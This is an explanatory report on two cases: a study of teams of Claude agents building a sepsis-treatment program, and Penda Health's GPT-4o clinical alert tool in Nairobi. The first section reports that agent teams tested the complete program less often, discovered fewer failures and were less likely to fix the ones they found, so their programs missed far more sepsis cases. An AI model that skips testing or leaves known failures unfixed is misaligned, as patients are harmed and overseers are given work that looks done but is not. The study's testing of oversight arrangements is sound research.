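Dividing work between agents can leave none of them responsible for such errors. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the agents' data made it impossible to meet both targets. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running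 the same Claude model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams tested the complete program on patient data less often, so they discovered its failures less often. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they did discover. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

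Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked for three of the five models and unevenly for the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The lead was the same model as the other coders and had no special knowledge of sepsis. It helped because it was assigned to run the whole program and had the authority to act on the result.

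Some of the gap may not be error. The two goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less, and the researchers treated the single agent's balance between the goals as the right one. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the lack of testing explained less of them.

### A second reader in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried using software to check human experts. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

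The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes part of the medical record. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow. Penda adjusted the threshold for red because early versions raised so many alerts that clinicians might have begun to dismiss them.

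*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The difference in diagnostic errors was about one in every 18 visits. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians learned to avoid some of the problems themselves.

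The physicians rated care from the records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government.

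A randomised trial at Penda then tested whether the tool helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a moderate benefit or none. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but correct use of antibiotics did not improve.

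Clinicians often did not do what the tool advised. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts in full, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Making the alerts binding would have prevented some of these lapses, but it would also have forced clinicians to follow the 4.2% that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate.

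The tool also depends on what the clinician has written down, because it can flag a missing temperature but cannot examine the patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who says it helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Njeri heard the abnormal sound herself through a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.
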